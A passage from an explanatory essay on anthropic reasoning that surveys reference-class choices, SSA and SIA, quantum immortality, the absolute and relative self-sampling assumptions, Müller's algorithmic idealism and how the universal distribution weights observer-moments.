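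This condition rules out the way of avoiding the doomsday argument that Bostrom wanted to keep available. Anyone who asks how many humans will ever live must include all of them in her reference class, and so must accept the shift in probability towards smaller totals. Brewer and colleagues accept this shift, but they think it is modest and that strong ordinary evidence can outweigh it.

They also claim that once a class is wide enough, widening it further doesn't change substantive conclusions. For example, the Welsh share of the world's population is the Welsh share of the United Kingdom's population multiplied by the United Kingdom's share of the world's. So if Alice treats herself as a random sample from the whole world, she learns about both factors, but what she learns about the Welsh share of the United Kingdom stays the same. They support this claim with intuitive arguments and leave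 a formal theory for later.

Their appendix shows, however, that one can treat the factors separately only if one's prior beliefs about them are independent, which they aren't in worlds A and B. Your share of all creatures is your share of humans times the human share of creatures. The first factor is five times as large in A as in B, but the second is almost five times as large in B, because B has more humans and no more animals than A. These differences nearly cancel, so the answer falls from 5/6 to about 1/2. If B also had five times as many animals as A, the human share would be the same in both and the wide class would give 5/6 again. The condition therefore excludes classes that are too narrow, but the choice among wide ones can still matter.

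### Counting every conscious perception

The physicist Don Page chooses the widest reference class that he thinks makes sense, which is all conscious perceptions. In *Typicality Defended* (2007), he treats one's present conscious perception, meaning everything one is aware of at once, as a random sample from this class. The absolute self-selection assumption also uses a single fixed class, made up of every observer-moment.

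Page was answering the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, who argued that nothing selected us at random and that we shouldn't calculate as though something had. In his example, a theory predicts one region of the universe in which an observer sees data D₁ and 999 regions in which an observer sees D₂. The probability that someone sees D₁ is 1, and so is the probability that someone sees D₂. These can't be the probabilities of what *you* will see, because they add up to 2 and you can't see both at once. Weighting the regions equally gives a probability of 0.001 for D₁ and 0.999 for D₂. Page agrees that nothing selected us at random, but he thinks we may calculate as if something had, just as a physicist who believes that every outcome of a quantum experiment occurs in some branch of reality can still calculate as if only one of them did.

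He allows that a theory on which we are unusual could still be true. Such a theory assigns a low probability to our evidence, but it might be simple or elegant enough that its prior probability is high enough to make up for this.

Page acknowledges that his argument doesn't single out conscious perceptions. The probabilities would also have to add up to 1 if the possible data were complete descriptions of planets, or everything recorded by a scientific civilisation. He prefers perceptions because they seem to him the most fundamental. This choice makes the boundary of the class depend on which creatures are conscious. If the million animals in A and B are conscious and have as many perceptions as humans, the answer is about 1/2, and if they have none, it is 5/6.

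### Lizards and toes

Dorr and Arntzenius drop the phrase "reference class" and ask what an observer is. They propose a constraint on priors that applies to hypotheses on which the total length of observers' lives is finite. Given such a hypothesis, the prior probability that you have some property should equal the share of all observer-time that you would expect beings with that property to occupy. The difficulty of choosing a reference class then becomes the difficulty of defining "observer", and the cases of the rocks and the five-toed bipeds help to test definitions. Dorr and Arntzenius doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line between observers and other things, but they don't count this against their principle.

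Dorr and Arntzenius defend the principle against an example from the physicist Sean Carroll. Two theories are identical except that one includes ten trillion intelligent lizards on a planet orbiting the star Tau Ceti. Carroll thinks we can't reject the lizard theory merely because we are human, yet random sampling seems to let us do so. Dorr and Arntzenius answer that the lizards would make almost no difference if both theories also predicted quadrillions of observers elsewhere. But they accept that if humans and lizards are the only candidates, our being human counts heavily against the lizard theory.

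The argument starts with an easier case, about DNA. On one theory, life has only a tiny chance of evolving in a given solar system, and any observers are likely to resemble us, with DNA that uses two kinds of base pair. A rival theory gives creatures like us the same chance, but makes human-like creatures with three or more kinds of base pair 10,000 times as likely to evolve. If we had known both theories before examining our DNA, finding two kinds would clearly have favoured the first. Now suppose the theories disagree about whether most such creatures have five toes or six. We have always known how many toes we have, but the force of evidence doesn't normally depend on when we got it. It is then hard to see why scaly skin should be treated differently from a sixth toe, unless the lizards' minds are so alien that we doubt whether they are observers.

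A short reply, *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures*, agrees with Carroll about the lizards but keeps random sampling. We pick out the star we call "Tau Ceti" by its relation to ourselves, as if we had pointed at it in the night sky, so the hypothesis includes the information that the lizards live somewhere else. Given that, we had no reason to expect to be lizards. This is a convincing account of Carroll's example, but it doesn't help with a theory on which lizard-like life is common in solar systems generally. Such a theory contains no information about where we are, so the comparison with toes still applies.

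### Observers in exactly your state

In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) return to the narrowest class so that they don't have to decide whether Neanderthals are enough like us to count. They define an observer's subjective state as everything she believes about herself and her surroundings at an instant. She should make predictions as if she had been chosen at random from all the observers in her subjective state, across all the universes a theory allows, with each universe weighted by its probability.

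In one medical example, a theory allows two universes, the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The first contains one observer in your state, who is about to have a heart attack. The second contains two, only one of whom is about to have one. A long list of universes drawn from the theory would have two of the second kind for every one of the first. Those three universes contain five observers in your state, three of whom are about to have a heart attack, so your risk is 60 per cent. Weighting each universe only by its probability, regardless of how many observers it contains, would give a risk of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2, or about 67 per cent.

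New evidence can still help you compare theories when you use such a narrow class, because you form the class before the evidence arrives. Before you read your instrument, your class includes people who will see 2.7 and people who will see 3.1, and a theory's likelihood is the fraction of them who, according to that theory, will see the reading you get. A reading you already have can't help you compare theories this way, since everyone in your state has it too. Azhar and colleagues allow that larger classes may be relevant to old evidence.

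A reference class of everyone in your subjective state also has trouble with Boltzmann brains, short-lived observers that random fluctuations might produce long after the stars have burnt out. A small fraction of them would have exactly your memories, all false. If the universe lasts long enough, even that fraction could vastly outnumber the ordinary people in that state. If you reason as though you were randomly selected from everyone in the class, you should then conclude that you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain and so never studied the physics that led you to this conclusion.

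Azhar and colleagues reject theories on which Boltzmann brains predominate, and their rule suggests one reason to do so. If such a theory were true, most brains in your state would dissolve or see chaos within a moment, so another second of orderly experience would be strong evidence against it. A sceptic can answer that once the second has passed, your memory of it may be false too.

One can also give up the equal weighting. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examine views that allow you to favour the hypothesis that you are one of the ordinary observers. They find this bias attractive as a reply to the sceptic, but it raises puzzles about principles that most philosophers want to keep, such as that your credences should follow the known chances.

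A wider reference class gives a more direct answer to the problem of Boltzmann brains. Most of these brains would have brief, rather unpleasant experiences and no memories like yours. Dorr and Arntzenius count all their lives as observer-time. On a theory with enough of them, hardly any observer-time is spent on experiences like drinking tea in a comfortable room, so having such an experience is strong evidence against the theory. This is the same kind of reasoning that counted against the lizards, and it isn't available with the narrowest class. A theory with many Boltzmann brains could still be more probable than its rivals if the only theories without them relied on some contrived mechanism and so deserved a very low prior.

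### How SIA cancels the size of the class

Neal shows that the choice of class stops mattering if one accepts SIA as well as SSA. In his derivation, as in Bostrom's original usage, SIA is only the supplement that multiplies each world's prior by the size of the reference class. Let n_A and n_B be the sizes of the class in worlds A and B, and k_A and k_B the numbers of observers there with your evidence. The class can be anything that includes all observers with your evidence. With equal priors, SSA alone gives

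P(A | your evidence) = (k_A/n_A) / (k_A/n_A + k_B/n_B).

SIA multiplies the prior of A by n_A and that of B by n_B, so

P(A | your evidence) = (n_A × k_A/n_A) / (n_A × k_A/n_A + n_B × k_B/n_B) = k_A / (k_A + k_B).

The class sizes have gone, and only the numbers of observers who could be you are left.

| Reference class | Members in A | Members in B | P(A), SSA alone | P(A), SSA with SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
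| Observers with your evidence | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Humans | 2 | 10 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Humans and animals | 1,000,002 | 1,000,010 | 0.500002 | 1/2 |

Neal suspects that if the choice of reference class doesn't affect the answer, the class was never part of the real reason for it. He therefore replaces both assumptions with a method he calls full non-indexical conditioning. You take into account that *someone* exists with exactly your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but not that this person is you.

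He illustrates this with an experiment on an unknown number of people, equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you consider only that some subject got this sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects rises from 0.05 to 0.069, which seems wrong, because everyone had to get some sequence. But you also know that this subject has your hair colour, your schooling and your taste in food. The probability that any given subject matches you in all these details is a tiny number ε, so the probability that one of n subjects does is very nearly nε. The probability of n subjects then becomes n/210, where 210 is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 20. For 20 subjects this is about 0.095, the same as under SIA, and the coin tosses make no difference.

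The method depends on details that seem irrelevant. Suppose that the people in the two dark rooms, where a machine creates one person on heads and two on tails, are alike in every respect. Someone with your memories then exists however the coin lands, so the probability of heads is 1/2 in the dark and stays 1/2 when the lamp shows room 1. But if the two people differ at all, say because a fly crawls up one person's wall and down the other's, tails gives two chances for your exact experience to occur. The probability of heads is then 1/3 in the dark and 1/2 in the light, as under SIA. Neal thinks only the second version is realistic.

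It also requires a universe small enough that nobody else is likely to have all your memories. Neal argues that a universe can be very large and still meet this condition. Even if each of the 10¹¹ neurons in a brain stored only one bit, the number of possible sets of memories would have about thirty billion digits, whereas he estimates that the observable universe contains no more than about 10⁴² observers. For now, he sets aside universes large enough to contain duplicates, partly because they would also raise problems for ordinary ideas about decisions and ethics.

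Neal's method can't use your observations to choose between theories if the universe contains enough duplicates of you. Dorr and Arntzenius find it "patently unreasonable" to ignore this possibility, which cosmologists take seriously. Using the narrowest reference class has the same defect because it is the same rule as Neal's. Both keep every world that contains at least one observer with your evidence and leave the relative probabilities of those worlds unchanged.

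### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is the case of the presumptuous philosopher. In Neal's version, two cosmological theories are equally plausible on ordinary evidence. One predicts about ten trillion intelligent species in the universe and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA considers the first theory a trillion times as probable as the second, before anyone does an experiment. If physicists then produce results that favour the second theory by a million to one, she will still put the odds at a million to one against it. She would think it more likely that the physicists made a mistake or committed fraud. Neal's own method leads to the same conclusion, because someone with your memories is more likely to exist if there are more observers.

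Neal answers that it depends on why the theories disagree about the number of observers. They may agree about the size of the universe and disagree only about how densely observers occur in it. One example is Marochnik's theory that planets like Earth can form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy. Suppose that zone holds one star in a hundred, and that on a rival theory such planets form everywhere. SIA then puts the odds at a hundred to one against Marochnik's theory. If astronomers find that the Sun lies in the zone, the odds return to even. Under SSA, with planet-dwellers as the reference class, the odds start even, and the same finding makes them a hundred to one in favour of Marochnik's theory.

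To decide between these answers, Neal imagines that a few intelligent plasma beings live in every star, whichever theory is true. Those in our Sun first count Earth's existence as evidence against Marochnik's theory, since it implies that few stars have such a planet. When they learn that the Sun is in the zone, they return to even odds, without using SSA or SIA. Neal compares this to finding a fish in an acidic lake, which doesn't tell you whether that species lives only in acidic lakes. The beings in the Sun can reach odds of a hundred to one in favour of Marochnik's theory if they use SSA with both kinds of observer in the reference class, but then they must have favoured it from the start merely because it makes planet-dwellers rare. Anyone who rejects the doomsday argument should reject that reasoning too.

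Favouring a theory because it predicts more observers is easier to accept when it predicts a hundred times as many than when it predicts a trillion times as many. Neal concedes that it seems presumptuous to become almost certain of an unchecked calculation because it yields a million times as many planets. He replies that intelligent species may interfere with each other. If life were extremely common, another species would probably have colonised Earth before humans evolved, or at least have made contact. In his model, the probability that someone with your memories exists is p × e^(−x), where p measures how readily life like ours arises and x is the expected number of species that would have interfered. Since x grows in proportion to p, this probability rises until x reaches 1 and then falls, so your existence favours denser populations only up to that point.

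Brewer and colleagues think Neal's method still infers too much. Suppose Alice, in her cell, considers the chance that life arises on a suitable planet and the chance that it then produces observers, and her prior for each is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. Under Neal's method, her existence alone makes her 99.9 per cent sure that the first chance is above one in a thousand. When Brewer and colleagues include the selection factor, the likelihood is proportional to the probability that at least one observer exists anywhere. Her existence then counts only against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers. But the same factor also leads them to accept the doomsday shift.

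Neal cannot use imaginary companions to support SIA's answer when the theories disagree about the size of the universe. The physicist Ken Olum has suggested giving larger universes a lower prior in proportion to their size, which would cancel SIA's shift toward them. Neal finds this contrived, but he also sees no firm basis for any prior about the shape or size of the universe, since natural selection may have given us reliable hunches about animals and weather but probably not about whether space is a sphere or a torus. He adds that supporters of the smaller universe could offset the larger one's advantage by postulating a trillion similar universes alongside theirs. He concludes that our intuitions about such cases are too unclear to refute SIA.

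Azhar and colleagues argue for rejecting SIA because it would let any hypothesis gain credibility just by adding a huge number of observers. They count observers when working out what a single theory predicts, but they don't let the count raise the prior of one theory over another. On their view, a person in one of the two dark rooms should give heads a probability of 1/3 if she knows that a fair coin decided whether there would be one person (heads) or two (tails). If she instead finds two theories equally plausible, one requiring the world to contain one person and the other requiring two, she should give each theory a probability of 1/2. Anyone who accepts 1/3 in the coin case needs a reason for treating ignorance of the laws so differently from ignorance of a coin toss.

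## What does "absolute" mean in the absolute self-selection assumption?

Under the absolute self-selection assumption (ASSA), you treat your present observer-moment as a draw from all observer-moments, so you don't have to choose a reference class. Different writers have used "absolute" to mean that the class is fixed, that experiences are more basic than worlds, or that the draw ignores which moment you were in before. The last meaning has caused the most argument because it affects whether you can use the rule to predict what will happen to you.

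### One class, unequal weights

In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney takes this draw from all the conscious moments in the universe, each so short that nothing perceptibly changes within it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that this is Bostrom's strong self-sampling assumption with a particular reference class.

Finney's version also weights moments differently. Bostrom divides each possible world's probability equally among the moments in the class. Finney assumes that every information pattern exists, including universes, so he doesn't ask which world is actual. He instead gives each moment a measure from the universal distribution, which favours patterns that short computer programs can produce.

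The ASSA is compatible with different answers to the same problem, because the answer can depend entirely on the choice of measure. Suppose that both outcomes exist in the case of the two dark rooms, with one person on heads and two on tails. If the moments of all three people have equal weight, the probability of heads is 1/3 in the dark and 1/2 once the lamp shows room 1, as under the self-indication assumption. If the moments of the person on heads weigh twice as much as those of either person on tails, the probability is 1/2 in the dark and 2/3 in the light, as under the self-sampling assumption.

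Finney treats the universal distribution as the important part and the choice between the ASSA and the older rule as a detail. Carlsmith goes further and doubts that the class of conscious moments is needed, since one can condition a distribution over all patterns directly on what one observes. But Finney admits that his principle seems to allow you to be a table or the number 3, so he considers only patterns similar to us in nature and complexity. These patterns again form a reference class, with the usual vague boundary.

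### Experiences without worlds

The computer scientist Paul Christiano gave the ASSA a different meaning in a 2011 post. Christiano thinks that someone who looks for the simplest explanation of his experiences will arrive at a universe with laws and a description of where his sense organs are in it. People normally then argue that this universe is real and that their experience results from something in it. Christiano's ASSA omits this step and starts from a probability distribution over possible experiences.

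On a modest reading that Carlsmith considers, Christiano is only saying that we should assign probabilities to centred worlds. Christiano has rejected this reading and says he applies his preference for simplicity to subjective states alone. Carlsmith therefore thinks the view includes a large metaphysical claim, for which neither Christiano nor Finney gives much argument, and he would separate that claim from the question of self-locating belief. A person can use the universal distribution and still believe in an ordinary physical world, as long as she thinks some computable process produces her observations. The two-room calculation supports this separation, because it used only three weights and would give the same result whether or not the rooms were real.

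### The absolute rule and the relative rule

The idea behind the ASSA goes back to the everything-list, a mailing list Wei Dai set up in the late 1990s. Its members contrasted the ASSA with the relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA), under which you treat your *next* observer-moment as drawn from a distribution that depends on your present one.

The ASSA gives absurd results if you use it to predict what you will experience next. Suppose you go to bed on Wednesday, one of you will wake on Thursday, and a billion copies of you will be awake on Friday. Friday then has far more of your moments, but you should still expect to wake up on Thursday, because a moment's weight doesn't determine when you will reach it.

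In a 2007 message to the list, Youness Ayaita argued that the two rules answer different questions. If you ask "What will I experience next?", you are interested only in moments that share your sense of who you are and whose last memory is of asking this question. Someone about to fall into a coma should include the moment when he wakes years later. If an accident is about to destroy his memory, the moment after the accident gets zero weight. A person who has already lost his memory and asks "Who am I?" is interested instead in the conscious observers who don't know who they are. Ayaita argued that each question has its own measure and that we don't need a fundamental one.

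This explains why the rules can give different numbers without contradicting each other. But it also means that a person who asks what will happen next leaves out her own death and every other outcome in which nobody remembers the question.

### Ten rounds

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of reality. Each branch has a weight equal to the probability of its result in standard quantum mechanics. Suppose a woman sits beside a device that measures a particle. One result, with probability 1/2, kills her instantly, and the other leaves her unharmed. The device makes ten such measurements.

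After n rounds, the branch on which she is alive has weight (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1/1024 after ten. Take one moment of her life before the first round and one after each round she survives, and let the measure of a moment be the weight of its branch. The total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 1/1024 = 2047/1024.

Under the ASSA, a draw from these eleven moments selects the first with probability 1024/2047, or about a half, and the last with probability 1/2047.

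Under the RSSA, she asks before each round what her next observer-moment will be. There isn't one on the branch where she dies, so only the surviving branch counts:

P(alive next | alive now) = (1/2) / (1/2) = 1.

She should expect to survive all ten rounds with probability 1¹⁰ = 1. If she counted death as one of the things that could happen to her, the probability would be (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024. The results differ only because the first calculation divides by the weight of the branches that still contain her. A friend watching from outside has a next moment on every branch, so he should expect her to be dead by the end with probability 1023/1024.

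### Quantum immortality

If some branch always exists on which you survive, the same reasoning applies to car accidents and old age, and you should expect to live forever. This idea is called quantum immortality, and debate over it led members of the everything-list to distinguish the two rules. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* traces the basic argument to the physicist Euan Squires, who described a quantum form of Russian roulette, and counts the physicist Max Tegmark among those who accept it. Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace accept many worlds but reject immortality. They see no reason to treat survival differently from any other outcome, and think we are in the same position as an observer in a single world governed by chance.

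Suppose the woman survives all ten rounds. If her evidence is that *someone* with her memories survived, it multiplies the odds in favour of many worlds by 1,024, because that outcome was certain on the many-worlds interpretation but had only a 1/1024 chance in a single random world. Papineau objects that she has the more specific evidence that *she* survived, which is no more likely on the many-worlds interpretation.

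*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* contains a reply based on personal identity. Many physicalists think a person is a series of momentary stages linked by psychological continuity. After the tenth round, "I" can then refer only to the survivor, so "I am the survivor" adds nothing to "there is a survivor". Someone who is among the 1 per cent to survive a disaster is in a different position, because the people who died were also real people, and she can be surprised that she was the lucky one. To defend his objection, Papineau needs a fact about who the tenth-round survivor is beyond the physical and psychological facts, which physicalists of his kind don't want to accept.

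His objection also counts against a popular explanation of why the constants of nature permit life. According to this explanation, many universes exist with different constants, and we could only find ourselves in one where life is possible. The philosopher Roger White replies that the other universes don't make it any more likely that *this* one permits life. Papineau's argument has the same structure as White's, yet Papineau, Carroll and Wallace have all shown sympathy for the explanation White criticizes.

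The reply to Papineau is strong against people who accept both many worlds and the stage view, but it applies only to deaths too sudden for the victim to notice. Most deaths are slow, and the relative rule can lead into moments of dying as well as any others. Under the absolute rule, Papineau can also keep his conclusion without any special facts about identity. If there are many worlds, the moments after the tenth round have a weight of 1/1024, and in a single random world they have a 1/1024 chance of existing. If we treat weight and chance alike, survival favours neither theory.

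### Why you are not a thousand years old

Critics of quantum immortality also appeal to our ages. If each life continued forever at full weight, its first hundred years would be only one ten-thousandth of its first million, and that fraction would approach zero over longer spans. If you regard your present moment as typical, you should then expect to be immensely old, so your actual age is strong evidence that lives don't continue forever at full weight.

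The ASSA allows for thousand-year-old versions of you to exist on some branches. Jacques Mallah has argued that these versions have so little measure that you are as unlikely to be one of them as to reach that age by pure luck in a single world. On this view, nearly all the measure belongs to moments at ordinary ages.

The relative rule allows a different answer. In a message headed *Many Pasts? Not according to QM*, Russell Standish (2005) explains that under the RSSA only the moment of birth comes from an absolute distribution, and every later moment follows from the one before. Everyone has to be young before being old, so your youth is no evidence about how long you will live.

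This blocks the objection, but it makes the RSSA unusable for a person who doesn't know what time it is. Bostrom's Mr Amnesiac, for example, needs a probability distribution over the moments he might be in now. If he had only the probabilities of each next step from each moment, he would not know which moment to start from.

### Mazer's condition

In the same exchange, Jesse Mazer (2005) proposed using the absolute rule for your present moment and the relative rule for your next one. He compared observer-moments to water tanks that constantly pump water into one another, an analogy Standish quotes. The amount of water in a tank is that moment's absolute probability, and the proportions in which the tank pumps water to other tanks are the relative probabilities of what comes next. In most arrangements the water levels would rise and fall, but Mazer finds it implausible that absolute probabilities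 change, since no clock exists outside the whole multiverse. He therefore requires each tank to receive as much water as it loses.

To test a pair of distributions, draw a moment from the absolute one, take one step by the relative one, and see whether each moment is as probable after the step as before it. In symbols, for every moment C,

P(C) = sum over all moments X of P(X) × P(X → C).

The absolute probabilities must be an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1, of the matrix of relative probabilities, so one step must leave them unchanged. Suppose there are only three moments. A always leads to B, B leads to A or C with probability 1/2 each, and C always leads to A. If each had an absolute probability of 1/3, the probability of A after one step would be 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2, not 1/3. The values 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C do stay the same. After one step, A has 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.2 ×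 1 = 0.4, B has 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and C has 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2.

In this small example, the relative probabilities determine the absolute ones. Mazer hoped that his condition, together with a theory of consciousness that limits which moments can follow which, would determine both kinds of probability for the real world. Nobody has such a theory, but the condition already has a consequence for the woman beside the device. Her moment before the first round has weight 1, and her surviving moment after it has weight 1/2. If she were certain to pass from the first to the second, the second would have weight 1, twice its actual weight. So at most half of the first moment's weight can pass to the second, and the rest must go elsewhere.

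Mazer accepts something close to this, which he calls "immortality with amnesia". Your stream of consciousness never ends, but a typical moment has no memory of being extremely old, so at some point you must forget. Perhaps your experience gets steadily simpler as you approach death, then gradually turns into that of another person with no memory of your life. Or perhaps advanced future minds like to erase most of their memories and live through a human life. This makes the two rules consistent, but few people who hope to live for ever would be satisfied with it. By Ayaita's test, a moment with no memory of you isn't one of your next experiences.

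Standish accepts that a theory can contain both kinds of probability, but he thinks the two assumptions still conflict, because you treat your own moment as drawn in a different way under each. Mazer answers that, under his condition, the probability that C comes next equals C's absolute probability if you ignore everything you know about your present moment. Once you take your present moment into account, the relative probabilities apply. Two moments of different people may have equal absolute weight, even though one is much more likely than the other to follow yours.

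### Copied twice

Dai pointed out that the ASSA gives no expectations about one's own future. In his example, a machine copies you at time 0 and then copies the copy at time 1, so at time 2 three people remember being you. He asked with what probability you should expect to be the original. Dai later rejected the ASSA, partly because of how he came to think about decisions.

If you go one step at a time, you have a 1/2 chance of remaining the original at the first copying, and the second copying doesn't affect the original, so your chance of ending up as the original is 1/2. If you count the people at the end, it is 1/3. The ASSA doesn't determine which answer is right, because it gives a weight to each moment but doesn't specify which moments continue which. In the pure form of the view, as Dai describes it, there is no such thing as remaining yourself or becoming your copy. You make your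 choices using the weights of all the moments, without linking them into lives.

*Summary of UDASSA* is less strict. In it, Finney says that if we face either a low-measure or a high-measure future, we should expect the high-measure one. This inference needs a link between present and future moments that he doesn't supply, and he leaves open whether you are first one moment and then another.

Mazer's condition would supply a link, but it doesn't settle Dai's case. If we give you a weight of 1 before the first copying, and assume that no weight comes in from elsewhere or leaks away, both answers pass the test:

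| | Original, time 1 | Copy, time 1 | Original, time 2 | Each of the other two, time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Equal shares at the end | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the second row, the copy has twice the original's weight at time 1 because of a copying that hasn't happened yet. That is hard to accept if someone could still cancel that copying. The condition does rule out giving every moment a weight of 1, since one moment can't pass its full weight to each of two successors.

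### Müller's law for the next moment

The physicist Markus Müller has developed the relative rule into a mathematical theory. In *Law without law*, Müller (2017) started from a single postulate, that universal induction determines the chances of what any observer sees next. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) divides this into two postulates. The first is that at each moment you are a "self state" (earlier called an "observer state"), an abstract pattern that for a human would include present experiences and memories, and that this pattern determines everything that can be said about your past and future. The second is that you will be in another state next, and that the chance of each possible state is what an ideal method of prediction would calculate from your present state alone.

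He motivates the theory with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan her brain and simulate her afterwards. She asks her doctor whether she will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that she already knows what will happen to her body and to the computer, and that there is nothing else to know. No later test can settle this, because the simulated person will say that she woke up whether or not the patient did. The same is true of the ten rounds, because only a survivor can be questioned afterwards.

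One response is that the question "What will I experience next?", like "Are viruses alive?", sometimes has no definite answer. Dai's pure view comes close to this. Müller finds it absurd to say that the patient can take part in the experiment but that we can say nothing about what she should expect.

In the simplest version of his theory, the bit model, a self state is a string of 0s and 1s, and each step adds one digit. Let P(x) be the weight that the universal distribution gives to outputs that begin with the string x. The chance that the next digit is b is then

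P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x).

If x had a weight of 0.10, x followed by 0 had 0.08, and x followed by 1 had 0.02, the chance of a 0 after x would be 0.8. Müller thus gets a relative rule from weights that don't depend on where you are. But these weights don't also provide an absolute draw, because the weights of all strings of a given length add up to 1 and there are infinitely many lengths, so the total is infinite.

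A theorem shows that if some computable random process produces the digits, these chances almost certainly approach the true ones as the string grows. A state that contains enough information about a lawful world will therefore usually be followed by what that world's laws predict. Sienicki (2024) cautions in *Algorithmic Idealism I* that the theorem doesn't prove that a computable process produces our world, and that the strongest results hold only for the bit model.

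For Finney, each additional copy of a pattern adds to its measure, even if the copies are identical. Müller argues that the number of copies doesn't affect what comes next, because you are the pattern they share, not one of the copies without knowing which. You should therefore not expect a Boltzmann brain's experiences, however many such brains the universe contains. He also concludes that turning off a simulation doesn't generally end the existence of the people in it, since every state has a next one. This resembles quantum immortality but is a weaker claim, because you are also a self state while unconscious under an anaesthetic, as McQueen and Müller (2026) point out in *Realism about the external world*.

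Copying is one of the problems Müller wants his theory to solve. He says that giving each of N copies an equal chance seems natural, but that it is unclear what to do if there are infinitely many copies, each slightly less like you than the last, or if the copies come into existence at different times, as in Dai's case. Even so, the bit model probably doesn't determine whether the probability is 1/2 or 1/3. The universal distribution depends on the computer used to define it, and Müller counts a result as a prediction only if it is the same for every choice of computer. Changing the computer can easily alter a single probability by more than the difference between 1/2 and 1/3.

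Merging is even harder for the bit model. In slides for a 2026 talk, Müller presents two thought experiments about a woman called Freya, part of his work with the physicist Caroline Jones. In one, a machine duplicates her inside a closed laboratory. Her colleague Wigner asks which side of the room she is on, and the machine destroys whichever copy answers more slowly. Wigner hears "the right" and concludes that Freya was there all along, although there had been a copy on each side. In the other, one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. Both then go back to sleep, lose their memories of the rooms, and become a single person again. She has good reason to think she is the woman who arrived that morning, but she can't say that she was the one in the blue room or the one in the green.

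Mazer's condition can handle the second case. If Freya has a weight of 1 at the start and each copy has 1/2, the merged Freya receives 1/2 from each and has a weight of 1 again. The bit model can't represent this merger because each string has only one possible predecessor, the same string without its last digit. McQueen and Müller therefore say that the agent "fundamentally never forgets anything". They regard this as a technical simplification that is clearly unrealistic in some cases, and Müller is working on a version of the theory in which a state can lose information.

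## How does the universal distribution assign weights to observer-moments?

To calculate anything with the absolute self-selection assumption (ASSA), you need to know how much each observer-moment weighs. UDASSA combines the ASSA with the universal distribution, which supplies the weights. Wei Dai proposed the combination on the everything-list. According to Issa Rice's notes *UDASSA*, Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011 and then credited Dai.

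Programs output strings of 0s and 1s, so the theory needs a way to write an observer-moment as a string. Finney's example is a man who eats chocolate ice cream and listens to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony on his thirtieth birthday. Suppose an advanced scanner records his neural activity, and a model of the brain then removes everything that doesn't affect the experience. The remaining pattern, written in some standard format, is the string for that moment. Nobody can do this today, but UDASSA only requires that such an encoding exists.

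### Random programs

Ray Solomonoff founded the theory behind the universal distribution in the 1960s, when nobody had a sound way to assign a probability to a hypothesis before seeing any data. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, explain his solution. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, and choose its program by tossing a fair coin for each binary digit, or bit. The universal distribution gives each string x the probability that the machine outputs x and then halts:

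m(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p for which U(p) = x.

Here U(p) is the output of program p, and ℓ(p) is its length in bits. A program of ℓ bits contributes 2^(−ℓ) because that is the chance that ℓ fair coin tosses produce it. If exactly three programs, say 101, 11000 and 11001, output some string, its weight is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16.

The machine must detect the end of its program without an end marker, so no program may be the beginning of another. Mathematicians call such a set of programs prefix-free. This condition keeps the total weight of all strings from exceeding 1. The total is less than 1 because some programs run forever.

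A hundred coin tosses would produce a string of a hundred 1s with probability 2^(−100), about one in 10³⁰, the same as for any other string of that length. But a short program can print a hundred 1s. If that program has 20 bits, the string's weight is at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million. Most strings of a hundred binary digits have no program much shorter than themselves, so their weights are far smaller. The length of the shortest program for a string x is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). Leonid Levin proved that the string's weight, m(x), is always within a constant factor of 2^(−K(x)), so longer programs can increase the weight only by a limited factor.

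Levin also proved that if a program can approximate a distribution from below, and describing that distribution takes k bits, then m gives each string at least about 2^(−k) times the weight that distribution gives it. LessWrong's *UDASSA* applies this to sampling assumptions. If describing a different rule for weighting observer-moments takes 20 bits, your present moment could be at most about a million times more probable under that rule than under UDASSA.

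### Which machine, and how to compute the weights

Different machines run different programming languages, so they give the same string different weights. The invariance theorem limits the difference. Solomonoff proved a version of it in the work that introduced what we now call Kolmogorov complexity, as *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* recounts. Suppose that c bits are enough for an interpreter that lets machine U run the programs of machine V. Every program for V then becomes a program for U that is c bits longer, so for every string x,

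m_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × m_V(x).

An interpreter in the other direction gives an upper limit in the same way. Switching machines therefore changes the weight of x by at most a constant factor that depends on the two machines but not on x.

A few extra bits matter a great deal when we compare two observer-moments, though they hardly affect the complexity of a string that contains gigabytes of information. If each interpreter takes 10 bits, changing the machine can alter the ratio of two weights by a factor of up to 2^20, or about a million. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, worried that one machine might make heads more likely and another tails, although the two predictions about what we will see can't both be right. He hoped that one machine would turn out to be the natural unit for all the others, but admitted that this was unlikely. Christiano also had no idea how to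 choose a machine.

No program can compute the universal distribution, whichever machine we use. To find m(x) exactly, we would need to know which programs halt and output x, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will halt. We can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding 2^(−ℓ) each time a program of length ℓ halts with output x. The total rises towards m(x), but we can't generally tell how close it is. Finney wondered whether anyone knew a bound on the remaining error. No program can supply a bound that shrinks to zero for every string, because we could then compute m(x) as accurately as we liked.

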